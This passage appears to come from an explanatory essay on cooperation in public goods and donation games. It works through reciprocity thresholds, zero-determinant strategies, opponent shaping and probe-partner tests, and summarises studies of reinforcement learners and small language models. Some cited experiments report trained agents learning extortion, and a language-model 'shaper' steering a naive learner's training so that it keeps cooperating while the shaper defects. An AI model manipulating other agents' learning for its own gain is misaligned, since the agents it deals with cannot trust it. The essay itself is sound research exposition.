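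This calculation assumes that Ann understands the game and ignores the future. If she expects her contribution to encourage others to contribute later, she may contribute even with weights of zero. She may also contribute because she is confused. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) describes a 1995 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which 75% of participants cooperated on average. He attributed about half of that cooperation to kindness and half to confusion about the payoffs. Mintz and Fu's Q-learners could also contribute because they hadn't learned that keeping their tokens paid slightly more.

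More sophisticated analysis can only partly make up for this. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that could explain a player's behaviour, to repeated public goods games. This kind of method might distinguish generally generous players from selfish ones. But two sets of weights with the same sum in every situation predict the same contributions, so more data from the same game won't separate them.

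### A public goods game as a set of donation games

The same limitation appears if we break the public goods game into pairs. A contributor pays a net cost of 1 − *r*/*N* for each token, and each of the other *N* − 1 players receives *r*/*N*. If we divide the cost equally among those players, one token is the same as *N* − 1 donations with

$$c=\frac{1-r/N}{N-1}, \qquad b=\frac{r}{N}$$

With four players and *r* = 1.6, contributing one token is equivalent to making three donations, one to each other player, that each cost the contributor 0.2 and give the recipient 0.4. The conditions for a social dilemma are also the same, because a donation has a cost when *r* is below *N*, and its benefit exceeds that cost when *r* is above 1.

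If Ann contributes all 20 of her tokens, she pays 4 towards each of the other three, and each of them receives 8. She pays 12 in total and receives 16 from Bob and Carol, so she ends with 24. Dan pays nothing and receives 24, so he ends with 44, and both payoffs are the same as before.

Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, state this equivalence for populations in which anyone can interact with anyone. To derive it, Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, look for a two-player game in which a player who meets each of the other members separately earns, on average, what it would earn in the group. For Ann's game, this gives a donation with a cost of 0.6 and a benefit of 1.2. Averaging over three partners divides both numbers by three, giving 0.2 and 0.4 again.

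The public goods game restricts these donation games by requiring each player to make the same choice towards everyone. If Ann could choose separately whether to give each of her three partners her full donation or nothing, she would have eight options. With the pool, she can only give to all three or to none.

In a pairwise design, Ann can stop giving to Dan and continue giving to Bob and Carol. Dan drops from 44 tokens to 36, exactly as he did when she withdrew from the pool, but Bob and Carol stay at 24. Ann saves 4 tokens and ends with 28, so greed could explain why she withholds from Dan. But if she were simply greedy, she would also stop giving to Bob and Carol. She gives to a partner when her weight for that partner is above 0.5, so we can now learn about one weight from each choice.

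Reducing a group from four players to two while keeping *r* the same raises the ratio of benefit to cost, so any extra cooperation could come from the better ratio. Chalub and Souza note that the two-player game they derive is not a two-player public goods game with the same *r*. At *r* = 1.6, a token in a two-player pool costs the giver 0.2 and gives the partner 0.8, so the benefit is four times the cost. In the four-player game, the combined benefit to the other three is twice the cost. A two-player pool with *r* = 4/3 would keep the ratio at two.

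Players in pairwise games can't always treat partners differently either. In many network models, each player uses a single strategy with all its neighbours, so it can't single one out, just as it can't when contributing to a pool. *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020) instead lets players cooperate with some neighbours while defecting against others. Cooperation and defection then coexisted in proportions that changed over time, and sometimes the dominant strategy changed across the whole system. Letting players choose separately for each neighbour can therefore change how a population behaves, as well as what a researcher can learn from its behaviour.

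Responding to each partner individually also gives a learning agent more to learn. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) studies reinforcement learners that play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and choose their partners. When the agents could identify their opponents, a cooperative agent had to learn to retaliate against every opponent that defected, while a defector could benefit by learning to exploit just one. The study suggests that this imbalance hindered cooperation. Agents that fail to retaliate in a pairwise experiment may therefore need more training.

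The equivalence with donation games has limits. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) reports that group interactions in general don't reduce to a sum of pairwise ones. One reason, which Hauert and McAvoy analyse, is that the multiplier may depend on how many people contribute. Suppose it rises steadily from 1 with one contributor to 1.6 with four. If all four players contribute 20, each receives a share of 32. The first player to withdraw then reduces every share by 11, and the second by 9. Because these reductions differ, no fixed *b* and *c* can describe the game. Each withdrawal still lowers everyone's share by the same amount, though, so a player still can't use it to punish only one member.

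### Small groups, local pools, exclusion and visible identities

This problem disappears in a group of two, because each member has only one partner. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models play five rounds of what the paper calls a public good game. Each model started with $100, and the pot grew by 30% before the two models split it evenly. Contributing a dollar therefore cost a model 35 cents and gave its partner 65 cents. Each model saw its partner's choice and reasoning after every round, so it could respond to that partner without affecting anyone else.

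However, a model that withholds a dollar still saves 35 cents, so even in a pair, retaliation and greed can lead to the same choice. Potter and colleagues measured the assets each model accumulated, which suits their question about whether similar models cooperate more. To tell whether a model was retaliating, a researcher would have to check whether it contributed less specifically after its partner had contributed little, preferably with a probe partner.

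Even in small local groups, a player cannot direct its contribution at one neighbour. In the smallest groups that Szolnoki and Perc simulated, each player on a square grid forms a group with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on each of them. It uses the same strategy in all five, so its contributions reach 12 other players. Eight of them share two groups with the contributor and receive 2*r*/5 each, while the other four share one group and receive *r*/5 each.

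The shares in this example are unequal, but the contributor's position on the grid determines them. Perc's model randomly assigns some players a larger share of the pool than others, so the contributor doesn't choose the shares there either. The argument therefore holds for unequal splits, as long as the contributor has no control over how the game divides the money. Li and colleagues gave their agents some control by letting them choose separately in each group, but an agent that withdrew from one group of five still hurt all four other members.

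Members of a group can single someone out if they can exclude people from the public good. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) starts from a standard public goods game and studies exclusion as a way to sustain contributions. If the three contributors in Ann's group shut Dan out and divide the multiplied pool of 96 tokens among themselves, Dan falls from 44 tokens to 20, and each contributor rises from 24 to 32. Only the exclusion is directed at Dan, since the contributions still benefit all remaining members equally. Exclusion also makes Ann's motive unclear again, because she gains 8 tokens and may care more about the larger share than about what Dan did. An experimenter could avoid this by destroying Dan's share, which would leave Ann at 24.

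In *Favor Trading*, Jacobson and Petrie (2013) made targeted reciprocity possible with a small change in the information people received. People rewarded members who had been generous to them and withheld rewards from those who hadn't, and contributions to the public good rose by 14%. This pattern can't occur within a single pool that everyone shares equally, because anything that rewards one member rewards them all. Information can help people decide whom to repay, but the game must also let them give to some members and not others. The public sessions that Hu and colleagues ran gave people the information but no way to direct their giving.

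### Is responding to one member already reciprocity?

A player can arguably show reciprocity without controlling who receives its tokens. Suppose Ann contributes only if Dan contributed in the previous round. A researcher could detect this rule by scripting the other three players and varying their contributions independently. If Ann's contributions followed Dan's and didn't depend on Bob's or Carol's, she would be responding to Dan in particular.

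Her rule also gives Dan some reason to contribute. If he keeps his tokens for one round, he gains 12, but Ann then keeps hers and he loses 8 in the next round, which isn't enough to deter him. If Bob follows the same rule, Dan loses 16, which deters him if he cares enough about the next round. So the objection is partly right. Players can respond to an individual through a shared pool, and can influence that individual if enough of them do so.

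However, direct reciprocity concerns how Ann *treats* Dan, and she is treating Bob and Carol the same way. Suppose Carol responds to Ann as Ann responds to Dan. When Ann punishes Dan by no longer contributing, Carol stops contributing too. She can't tell from the contributions whether Ann was punishing a free-rider or had become one.

Researchers also can't tell what Ann is reciprocating. When Bob contributes 20 tokens, he gives 8 to Ann and 8 to Carol. If Ann then contributes more, she may be responding to what Bob did for her, which is direct reciprocity, or to what he did for Carol, which is indirect reciprocity. Bob always gives Ann and Carol the same amount, so varying his contribution can't separate these explanations. In a pairwise design, a researcher could script Bob to help Ann and refuse Carol, or the reverse, and see whether Ann responds to how he treats her or to how he treats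 Carol.

Researchers can keep the public goods game and add a second stage in which players act on one another. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) has language models play Ann's game and then lets them spend tokens to punish others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a punishment stage to measure what contributions alone can't show, namely whether agents punish low or high contributors and whether agents that receive punishment deal out more of it in the next round. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, tended to punish high contributors more. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relationship to the punishment it dealt in the next.

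## Direct reciprocity in pairs and in groups

The ability to respond to each partner separately matters most when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can then base its future behaviour on what the others do now. A group of reciprocators can sustain cooperation under the same conditions as a pair, but it copes much worse with a member who never reciprocates.

### Tit-for-tat in a pair

Suppose Dan plays tit-for-tat in a repeated donation game with Ann, so he gives first and then copies her previous move. If Ann gives, she pays *c* now and Dan gives her *b* in the next round, provided there is one. If she refuses, she saves *c* now and receives nothing in the next round. With a continuation probability of δ, giving pays at least as well as refusing when

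$$\delta b \ge c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

Dan looks back only one round, so the same comparison applies to each of Ann's moves. She therefore can't do better with a more complicated pattern of giving and refusing. When the condition holds, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, so two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

In the running example, Ann's contribution of 20 tokens is equivalent to three donations that each cost her 4 tokens and give the recipient 8. The threshold continuation probability is therefore 4/8, or 0.5. At that probability the game lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation needs very little repetition to be worthwhile.

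Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes, though. If Dan refuses once by accident, Ann refuses in the next round while Dan gives, then Dan refuses while Ann gives, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) includes two strategies that can recover. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes gives even after the partner has refused. Win-stay, lose-shift gives after a round in which both players gave or both refused, and refuses after any other round.

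If Ann forgives too often, Dan has no incentive to give. Suppose the game is very long and she gives with probability *x* after Dan has refused. Dan's giving then raises his expected return by only (1 − *x*)*b*, so giving is worthwhile only if *x* is at most 1 − *c*/*b*, which is 0.5 here. At exactly 0.5, giving costs Dan 4 tokens and brings him 4 more on average, so he can expect to earn the same whether he gives or refuses.

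Theorists call a strategy that fixes the partner's payoff in this way an equalizer. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses equalizers to prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every pairwise social dilemma, whether players rely on direct experience, reputation or both. The proof doesn't require the game to go on forever.

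### The same threshold in a group

Now suppose that the players use a shared pool and follow a strict rule, which is to contribute until anyone fails to and then never contribute again. For each token, a player gains *r* − 1 in every round of full contribution. A player who keeps the token gains *r*(*N* − 1)/*N* from the others' contributions in that round and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

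$$\frac{r-1}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{r(N-1)}{N}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{N-r}{r(N-1)}$$

With four players and *r* = 1.6, the threshold is 2.4/4.8, or 0.5 again. A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens in that round (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32). At a continuation probability of 0.5, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the expected loss equals the gain.

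The group and its equivalent pairwise donation games have the same threshold at every *N* and *r*. In the donation games, this threshold is the cost of a donation divided by its benefit. If cooperation can be an equilibrium in the pairs, it can also be one in the group, so something else must make cooperation harder in the group.

Group size alone isn't the difficulty either. With *r* fixed at 1.6, the threshold rises to 0.58 in a group of ten and 0.62 in a group of a hundred, and never exceeds 0.625. If *r* grows with the group so that the marginal per-capita return stays at 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.17 in a group of ten, because each free-rider then puts a much larger public good at risk.

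### One player who never gives

Suppose Dan never contributes. Under the strict group rule, Ann, Bob and Carol contribute in the first round, see that Dan hasn't, and stop for good. If the four instead play separate donation games in pairs, and Ann, Bob and Carol use tit-for-tat, they stop giving to Dan but keep giving to one another. Cooperation therefore continues in three of the six pairs.

| | Round 1, pool or pairs | Later rounds, pool | Later rounds, pairs |
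|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Carol, each | 24 | 20 | 28 |
| Dan | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| Group total | 116 | 80 | 104 |

Dan does equally badly in both games after the first round. But when he refuses to cooperate in the group, the other three lose all the benefits of cooperation, while in pairs they lose only what they would have gained from dealing with him.

This problem gets much worse as groups grow. If each player has a 90% chance of being a reciprocator, Ann has a 90% chance of cooperating with any given partner in a pairwise game. Under the strict group rule, all the others have to be reciprocators, and the chance of that is 73% in a group of four, 39% in a group of ten and about 0.003% in a group of a hundred.

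Ann, Bob and Carol could adopt a more tolerant rule and contribute whenever at least two others contributed in the previous round. They could then continue without Dan and earn 24 tokens each instead of 20. If Bob stops as well, he gains 12 tokens once and then loses 4 in every later round, so the continuation probability must be at least 0.75 to keep him contributing.

But this rule also protects free-riders who would otherwise have contributed. If all four players follow it and everyone is contributing, any one of them can stop and earn 44 tokens per round instead of 32, because the other three will continue. A stricter rule would deter that player, but it would also let Dan end cooperation for everyone.

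Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this kind of reciprocity in sizeable groups in 1988. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) report that earlier work on defectors playing against threshold versions of tit-for-tat found that large groups were more likely to end up in selfish states. This may be because a reciprocator in pairwise games can be strict with one partner and lenient with another, but in a group has to apply one level of tolerance to everybody.

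### Responding in proportion

A group strategy can respond gradually to how many others contribute. Hilbe and colleagues study *proportional tit-for-tat*, in which a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed in the previous round. If two of the three other players contributed, Ann contributes with probability 2/3.

Proportional tit-for-tat belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies. William Press and Freeman Dyson identified this family in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012, and later work extended it to groups. A player who uses such a strategy in a very long game enforces a straight-line relation between its own average payoff and the average payoff of the others, no matter what they do:

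$$\text{others' average} = s \times \text{own payoff} + (1-s)\,l$$

The slope *s* measures how closely the others' payoffs follow the player's own, and the baseline *l* is what everyone would earn if they all used the strategy. With proportional tit-for-tat the slope is 1, so the player always earns the average of the others' payoffs.

A slope of 1 means that Dan can't earn more than Ann in a pair, but it gives her much less control over him in a group. Suppose Bob and Carol always contribute, Dan never does, and Ann uses proportional tit-for-tat. Ann earns an average of 28 tokens a round, and so do the other three as a group. But Dan earns 41.3 while Bob and Carol earn 21.3 each, so Ann's strategy doesn't stop Dan from free-riding on Bob and Carol.

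If Bob and Carol also use proportional tit-for-tat, one permanent free-rider still destroys cooperation, but more slowly. Each of the three sees the other two contribute and Dan contribute nothing, so their chance of contributing falls by a third every round, from 100% to 67%, 44%, 30% and eventually zero.

The milder response is also a weaker deterrent. When Dan contributes 20 tokens, it costs him 12 and makes each of the others slightly more likely to contribute next time. They then respond to one another, so some of the effect carries over into later rounds. Adding up these returns gives the continuation probability at which contributing pays. Here it is beside the threshold for the strict rule, with *r* fixed at 1.6:

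| Group size | Stop for good after any free-riding | Proportional tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.994 |

In a group of 100 players, proportional tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if the game lasts more than 160 rounds on average. Under the strict rule, an average of less than three rounds is enough, but cooperation collapses after a single lapse.

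Two other kinds of zero-determinant strategy will matter for learning agents. An *extortionate* strategy has a slope between 0 and 1 and a baseline equal to the payoff when nobody cooperates. For example, suppose Ann and Dan play as a pair, and Ann gives 60% of the time after Dan has given and never after he has refused. Giving costs Dan 4 tokens and returns 4.8 on average, so his best response is to give every time. He then gains 0.8 tokens a round while Ann gains 5.6, compared with 4 each if both always gave.

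A *generous* strategy also has a slope between 0 and 1, but its baseline is the payoff for full cooperation. A player who uses it never earns more than the others' average and can recover from mistakes. Hilbe and colleagues show that a permanent free-rider does better than a group of generous players unless the generous players' slope is at least 1 − 1/(*N* − 1). This minimum is 2/3 in a group of four. In a group of a hundred it is 0.99, which allows almost no generosity.

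For Ann's game, this means players can contribute at most 25% of the time after a round in which nobody else contributed. If Ann, Bob and Carol are this forgiving and Dan never contributes, the three end up contributing half the time. Dan then averages 32 tokens, the same as he would earn under full cooperation, while the others average 22. In the equivalent donation games, Ann could forgive a partner's refusal up to half the time without making permanent refusal more profitable for him. Players in a group can therefore forgive less than players in a pair, even when the costs and benefits are the same.

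### Which strategies survive

Cooperation can be an equilibrium, but a population may not reach it or stay there. To study this, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 100 players who copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Players could always contribute, always free-ride, or use proportional tit-for-tat, one extortionate strategy or one generous strategy. The multiplier was 2.

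In groups of four, extortioners or proportional tit-for-tat players could spread among free-riders, and generous players then took over. Unconditional contributors do as well as generous players when playing among them, so they later multiplied, which let free-riders back in. In groups of eight, the population ended up with free-riders or extortioners. Generous strategies were the most common only in groups smaller than six.

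A second set of simulations allowed any strategy based on the previous round, with a multiplier of 2.4. Average payoffs again fell as groups grew. Win-stay, lose-shift, which in a group means contributing only after everyone has made the same choice, also became less common but remained more common than expected by chance. Under this strategy, the punishment for free-riding is one round in which nobody contributes. In Ann's game, where *r* = 1.6, a free-rider would gain 12 tokens and then lose 12, so the punishment just cancels the gain with four players, but free-riding would be profitable with five.

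Because the multiplier stayed fixed within each set of simulations, each member's return from a contributed token fell as groups grew. At a multiplier of 2, it was 0.5 in groups of four and 0.25 in groups of eight. Hilbe and colleagues mention work in which win-stay, lose-shift remained successful when this return was held constant. Their own simulations are good evidence that repetition alone fails in large groups when each member's share of the benefit shrinks, but they don't separate the effect of the shrinking share from the effect of having more people to respond to.

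Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, measured what fraction of cooperative strategies could resist every non-cooperative newcomer. Games with more players reduced this fraction relative to the corresponding fraction for defecting strategies, and longer memories increased it. Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve in populations of ten players. When the players met in pairs, memory lengthened and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played one game, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

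A long memory helps because it lets players punish somebody who defects only occasionally. But players in Stewart and Plotkin's model remember how many times their opponents cooperated, not which opponents did. This simplification is possible because a player's payoff in a public goods game doesn't depend on which opponents cooperate. It also leaves out who did what, which is one of the most useful things a person remembers about others.

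A 2024 objection, which applies to pairs as well as groups, is that most models of reciprocity let players only give or refuse, whereas people can often choose how much to give. A player who has that choice can practise *ambiguous reciprocity*, giving more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one. In simulations of a game with variable transfers, players who answered generosity with greater generosity often spread at first. Small random changes in their strategies then left them vulnerable to ambiguous reciprocators, who were later replaced by players who always returned less than they had received. Cooperation lasted only if the modeller excluded ambiguous strategies, and extending the game from 100 to 1,000 interactions made almost no difference. Cooperation became much more robust when groups also competed with one another.

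Nowak's results for pairs are far more favourable to cooperation. With 100 players and rare mutations, many of his simulated prisoner's dilemmas stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, all of them reached the maximum payoff. Frequent mutation maintains a mixture of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that would let defectors return.

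These results are compatible, since Nowak's players had only two actions and so couldn't respond to a large gift with a slightly smaller one, as players in a public goods game with 20 tokens can. The dispute is a reason to distrust general claims that repetition produces cooperation, and to check how many actions the players had before comparing experiments.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

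A reinforcement learner has a similar problem starting reciprocity, even though it doesn't copy successful players. Suppose its partner gives with probability *p* after receiving a donation and *q* after a refusal. In a long game, giving raises the learner's payoff only if *b*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *c*, so in the running example *p* must be more than 0.5 above *q*.

Two untrained agents usually act much the same whatever the partner has just done, so *p* − *q* is close to zero and both learn to refuse. The more they refuse, the fewer chances they have to learn how to respond to a partner who gives. Each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, and doesn't account for the possibility that reciprocating now could teach the other to cooperate later.

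*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each copy was trained with PPO to maximise its own payoff. After training, each earned 1.00 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection. This outcome is common but not inevitable. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Q-learners settled at partial cooperation.

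### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Write θ_A for the adjustable numbers that determine Ann's behaviour, θ_D for Dan's, and *V* for the payoff each expects. An ordinary learner changes θ_A in the direction that increases

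$$V_A(\theta_A,\ \theta_D)$$

With LOLA, Ann instead increases her payoff after Dan's next learning step, which has size η:

$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\ \theta_D + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_D} V_D(\theta_A,\theta_D)\big)$$

If Ann gives only after Dan has given, Dan's next learning step makes him more likely to give. LOLA includes this benefit to Ann, which the ordinary formula leaves out. Two LOLA agents that trained together in the prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat.

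Garcia Segura and colleagues summarise LOLA's serious limitations. The agent has to know how its opponent learns, it considers only the opponent's next update, and its calculations are noisy. Later methods such as Model-Free Opponent Shaping let the agent observe many of the opponent's updates and learn from experience how to influence them. These methods usually treat one agent as a fast, naive learner and the other as a slower learner that shapes the first.

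*Shaping with varied partners.* In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, one agent takes both of these roles. Its weights change slowly during training, while within a game it adapts quickly to the history of play. Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly generated partners, without being told which kind it faced. A random partner had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

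Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate under both the paper's new training method and a standard one. They learned mutual defection when the researchers either removed the random partners or told the agents at the start which partner they had.

Further experiments show how varied partners could lead to cooperation. Agents trained only with random partners learned to work out a partner's strategy and find the best response within a single game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion because its partner would adapt to unfair terms, just as Dan did when Ann gave 60% of the time. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and over time both became cooperative.

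This may also explain why telling agents their partner's identity prevented cooperation. An agent that already knows it faces another learner can defect from the first round without observing its partner's behavior, so its partner has no adaptation to exploit.

It seems unlikely that the agents picked up a habit of cooperating from the random partners, because few of those partners reward cooperation. If *p* and *q* are independent random numbers, *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.5 only one time in eight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adapting to varied partners can lead selfish learners to cooperate, at least in this game. Training with randomised social preferences, which we discuss under helping and attack, varies the partners in a different way.

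Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted opponent shaping to the language model gemma-2-2b-it. One copy was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game changed the naive learner's behaviour in the next. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far.

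| Training | First agent's payoff per round | Second agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper with a bonus for mutual cooperation, and naive learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Without the bonus, the shaper reduced its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while to keep the naive learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In the end the shaper defected almost every round while the naive learner cooperated. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting, so it had learned a bad strategy even for maximizing its own reward. It may have been trying defection too rarely by then to discover that defecting earned more.

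In the last row, the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. This shows that shaping can lead a partner to cooperate when the shaper is rewarded for that outcome, but it gives no reason to expect a selfish shaper to encourage cooperation. A naive learner that was given extra information about past play, but not trained to shape, did not reproduce the exploitation.

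Researchers designed the learning rules in the experiments above by hand. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to produce the rule. In their system, DUOS, the network takes the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves as input after every 20-round match, then changes how likely the agent is to cooperate after each outcome. It does not have access to the opponent's parameters or learning method.

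They trained the rule to maximise payoffs over a long series of matches. In the first stage, 40% of the training was against naive learners, 40% against copies of DUOS, and the rest against agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS's strategy frozen after the first match, to test whether its changing behaviour had caused this. In the replay, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. This is strong evidence of shaping, because if a fixed strategy had been enough to induce cooperation, the naive learner would have cooperated in the replay too.

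DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% near the end. However, when Lee and colleagues trained it against copies, they rewarded both agents with the average of their two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each agent under that reward, so the result can't show that purely selfish shapers would learn to cooperate. The evidence from co-player inference is better on this point because each agent in that work maximised its own payoff.

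DUOS had the highest average score in a prisoner's dilemma tournament even though it scored less than its opponent in six of eight match-ups. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, so an agent that cooperates and scores slightly less than its opponent can score more than one that wins 2.10 to 1.30.

### Testing reciprocity with probe partners

If two agents cooperate in every round, we can't tell whether either is a reciprocator. Two tit-for-tat players would produce this record, and so would two agents that always cooperate. A probe partner separates these possibilities because the experimenter controls what the agent has to respond to. Here is how four kinds of agent would behave with three different probes, if the game is long enough for reciprocity to pay:

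| Agent | Probe always gives | Probe never gives | Probe plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Tit-for-tat | Gives | Gives once, then refuses | Gives |
| Patient and selfish, knows the probe's strategy | Refuses | Refuses | Gives |
| Never gives | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All but one of these agents cooperate with a tit-for-tat probe, so this probe alone reveals little about their motives. The probe that always gives identifies the patient, selfish agent, which has no reason to repay help it will receive anyway. The probe that never gives shows whether an agent can protect itself from exploitation.

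Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against four probes: strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, strongly generous and mildly generous. Following an earlier study of people, each probe chose its moves with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous round. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each probe.

Jung and colleagues calculated two scores. The first is how much more often the model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The second is how much less often it cooperated after the partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. A model that always cooperates scores zero on both. Tit-for-tat would score 1 on the second, because it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after the partner has defected.

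The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gemma-3-12B-it, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7b and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which are small by current standards. Those trained mainly to follow instructions often didn't retaliate, which made them easy to exploit. Models trained to reason before answering tended to give too much weight to immediate payoffs. A brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal, which suggests they had some capacity for reciprocity that the basic prompt didn't bring out.

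Jung and colleagues treat a small difference between partners as a failure to adapt, but careful self-interest could also produce it. Extortion works by making cooperation the victim's best response. A patient agent that cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate with both extortionate and generous probes, at least until near the end of the game, so its score would be close to zero. A large difference shows that the agent will give up points to resist unfair treatment, as people often do. Adding a probe that always cooperates would help distinguish selfish agents from passively compliant ones, because only the selfish agents would exploit it.

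The drop after exploitation is also incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from tit-for-tat. Both score 1, but after exploiting a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating while win-stay, lose-shift defects again. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to report how the agent behaves after it exploits a partner.

Fixed probes can't reveal shaping because they don't learn. To detect it, an experimenter needs a partner that learns and a comparison like the one in which Lee and colleagues froze DUOS after its first match.

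### More than two learners

The experiments on co-player inference, language-model shaping and DUOS all used two-player games. The co-player inference agents met a varied population during training, but only one partner at a time. Jung and colleagues also ran societies of five language-model agents in which every pair played for ten rounds. They hid the agents' identities, so an agent could respond to its partner during a match but couldn't recognise it later. Herings and colleagues found that independent Q-learners in groups that share a pool often became conditional cooperators, but those agents weren't trained to influence one another's learning.

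Shaping is likely to be harder through a pool than in a pair. Suppose Ann uses proportional tit-for-tat to teach Dan to contribute, while Bob and Carol ignore what he does. Contributing 20 tokens costs Dan a net 12 and raises Ann's chance of contributing by a third, which earns him an average of only 2.7 tokens in the next round. In the equivalent donation game with Ann, giving would cost him 4 tokens and earn him 8 in return. Ann can teach Dan to cooperate on her own in a pair, but in the pool she needs Bob and Carol to reward him too.

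Hilbe and colleagues simulated a related situation, in which one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest of the group gradually switched to strategies with higher payoffs. In small groups, a reciprocating player tended to make the others more cooperative. In groups of eight, the others adopted largely the same strategies whichever strategy the fixed player used, except that they free-rode on an unconditional contributor. The adapting players chose among five predefined strategies and the multiplier was again fixed at 2, so neural networks might behave differently.

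A direct test could put one shaper with three naive learners, once in a game with a shared pool and once in separate donation games with the same costs and benefits. If the shaper succeeded only in the donation games, the difference would come from its ability to treat each learner separately.

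## Reputation in pairs and in groups

Tit-for-tat only works if Ann and Dan are likely to meet again. If they aren't, Dan can refuse to help Ann without her being able to refuse him in return. But if Bob hears about it, he can refuse to help Dan when they meet, so Dan loses Bob's help instead of Ann's. This *indirect reciprocity* doesn't require any two people to meet more than once. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, it relies on the whole group's memory instead of each player's own.

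### The value of a good name

In the standard model, players from a large population meet at random to play donation games, in which a donor decides whether to give to a recipient. An observer then labels the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the new label. A *social norm* specifies which acts earn a good label. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025), the norm also includes an action rule, which specifies what donors should do.

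Suppose donors give to good recipients and refuse bad ones. A player keeps a label until their next turn as donor, and on average they will be a recipient once before then. A good label is therefore worth *b*, the benefit of one donation. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, giving to a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label by only 1 − 2μ, so giving pays when

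$$(1-2\mu)\,b > c$$

In the running example, where a donation costs 4 tokens and gives the recipient 8, observers have to be right more than 75% of the time. This calculation assumes that the game continues indefinitely and that players value later rounds as much as the current one.

### Refusing a bad recipient

The simplest norm is *image scoring*, which labels donors good if they give and bad if they refuse, regardless of who the recipient was. Suppose Dan has a bad name and Ann is his donor. If she refuses him, she saves 4 tokens but gets a bad name herself, which will cost her 8. She therefore does better by giving to Dan, just as she does by giving to Bob. But if everyone reasons like Ann, Dan loses nothing by having a bad name and can keep refusing. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* notes that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable,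 meaning it can't keep out small numbers of newcomers who behave differently. Players who always defect can invade, and mistakes also damage cooperation.

Other norms take the recipient's reputation into account. All four norms below approve of giving to a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, but they differ about bad recipients:

| Norm | Donor who gives to a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient |
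|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
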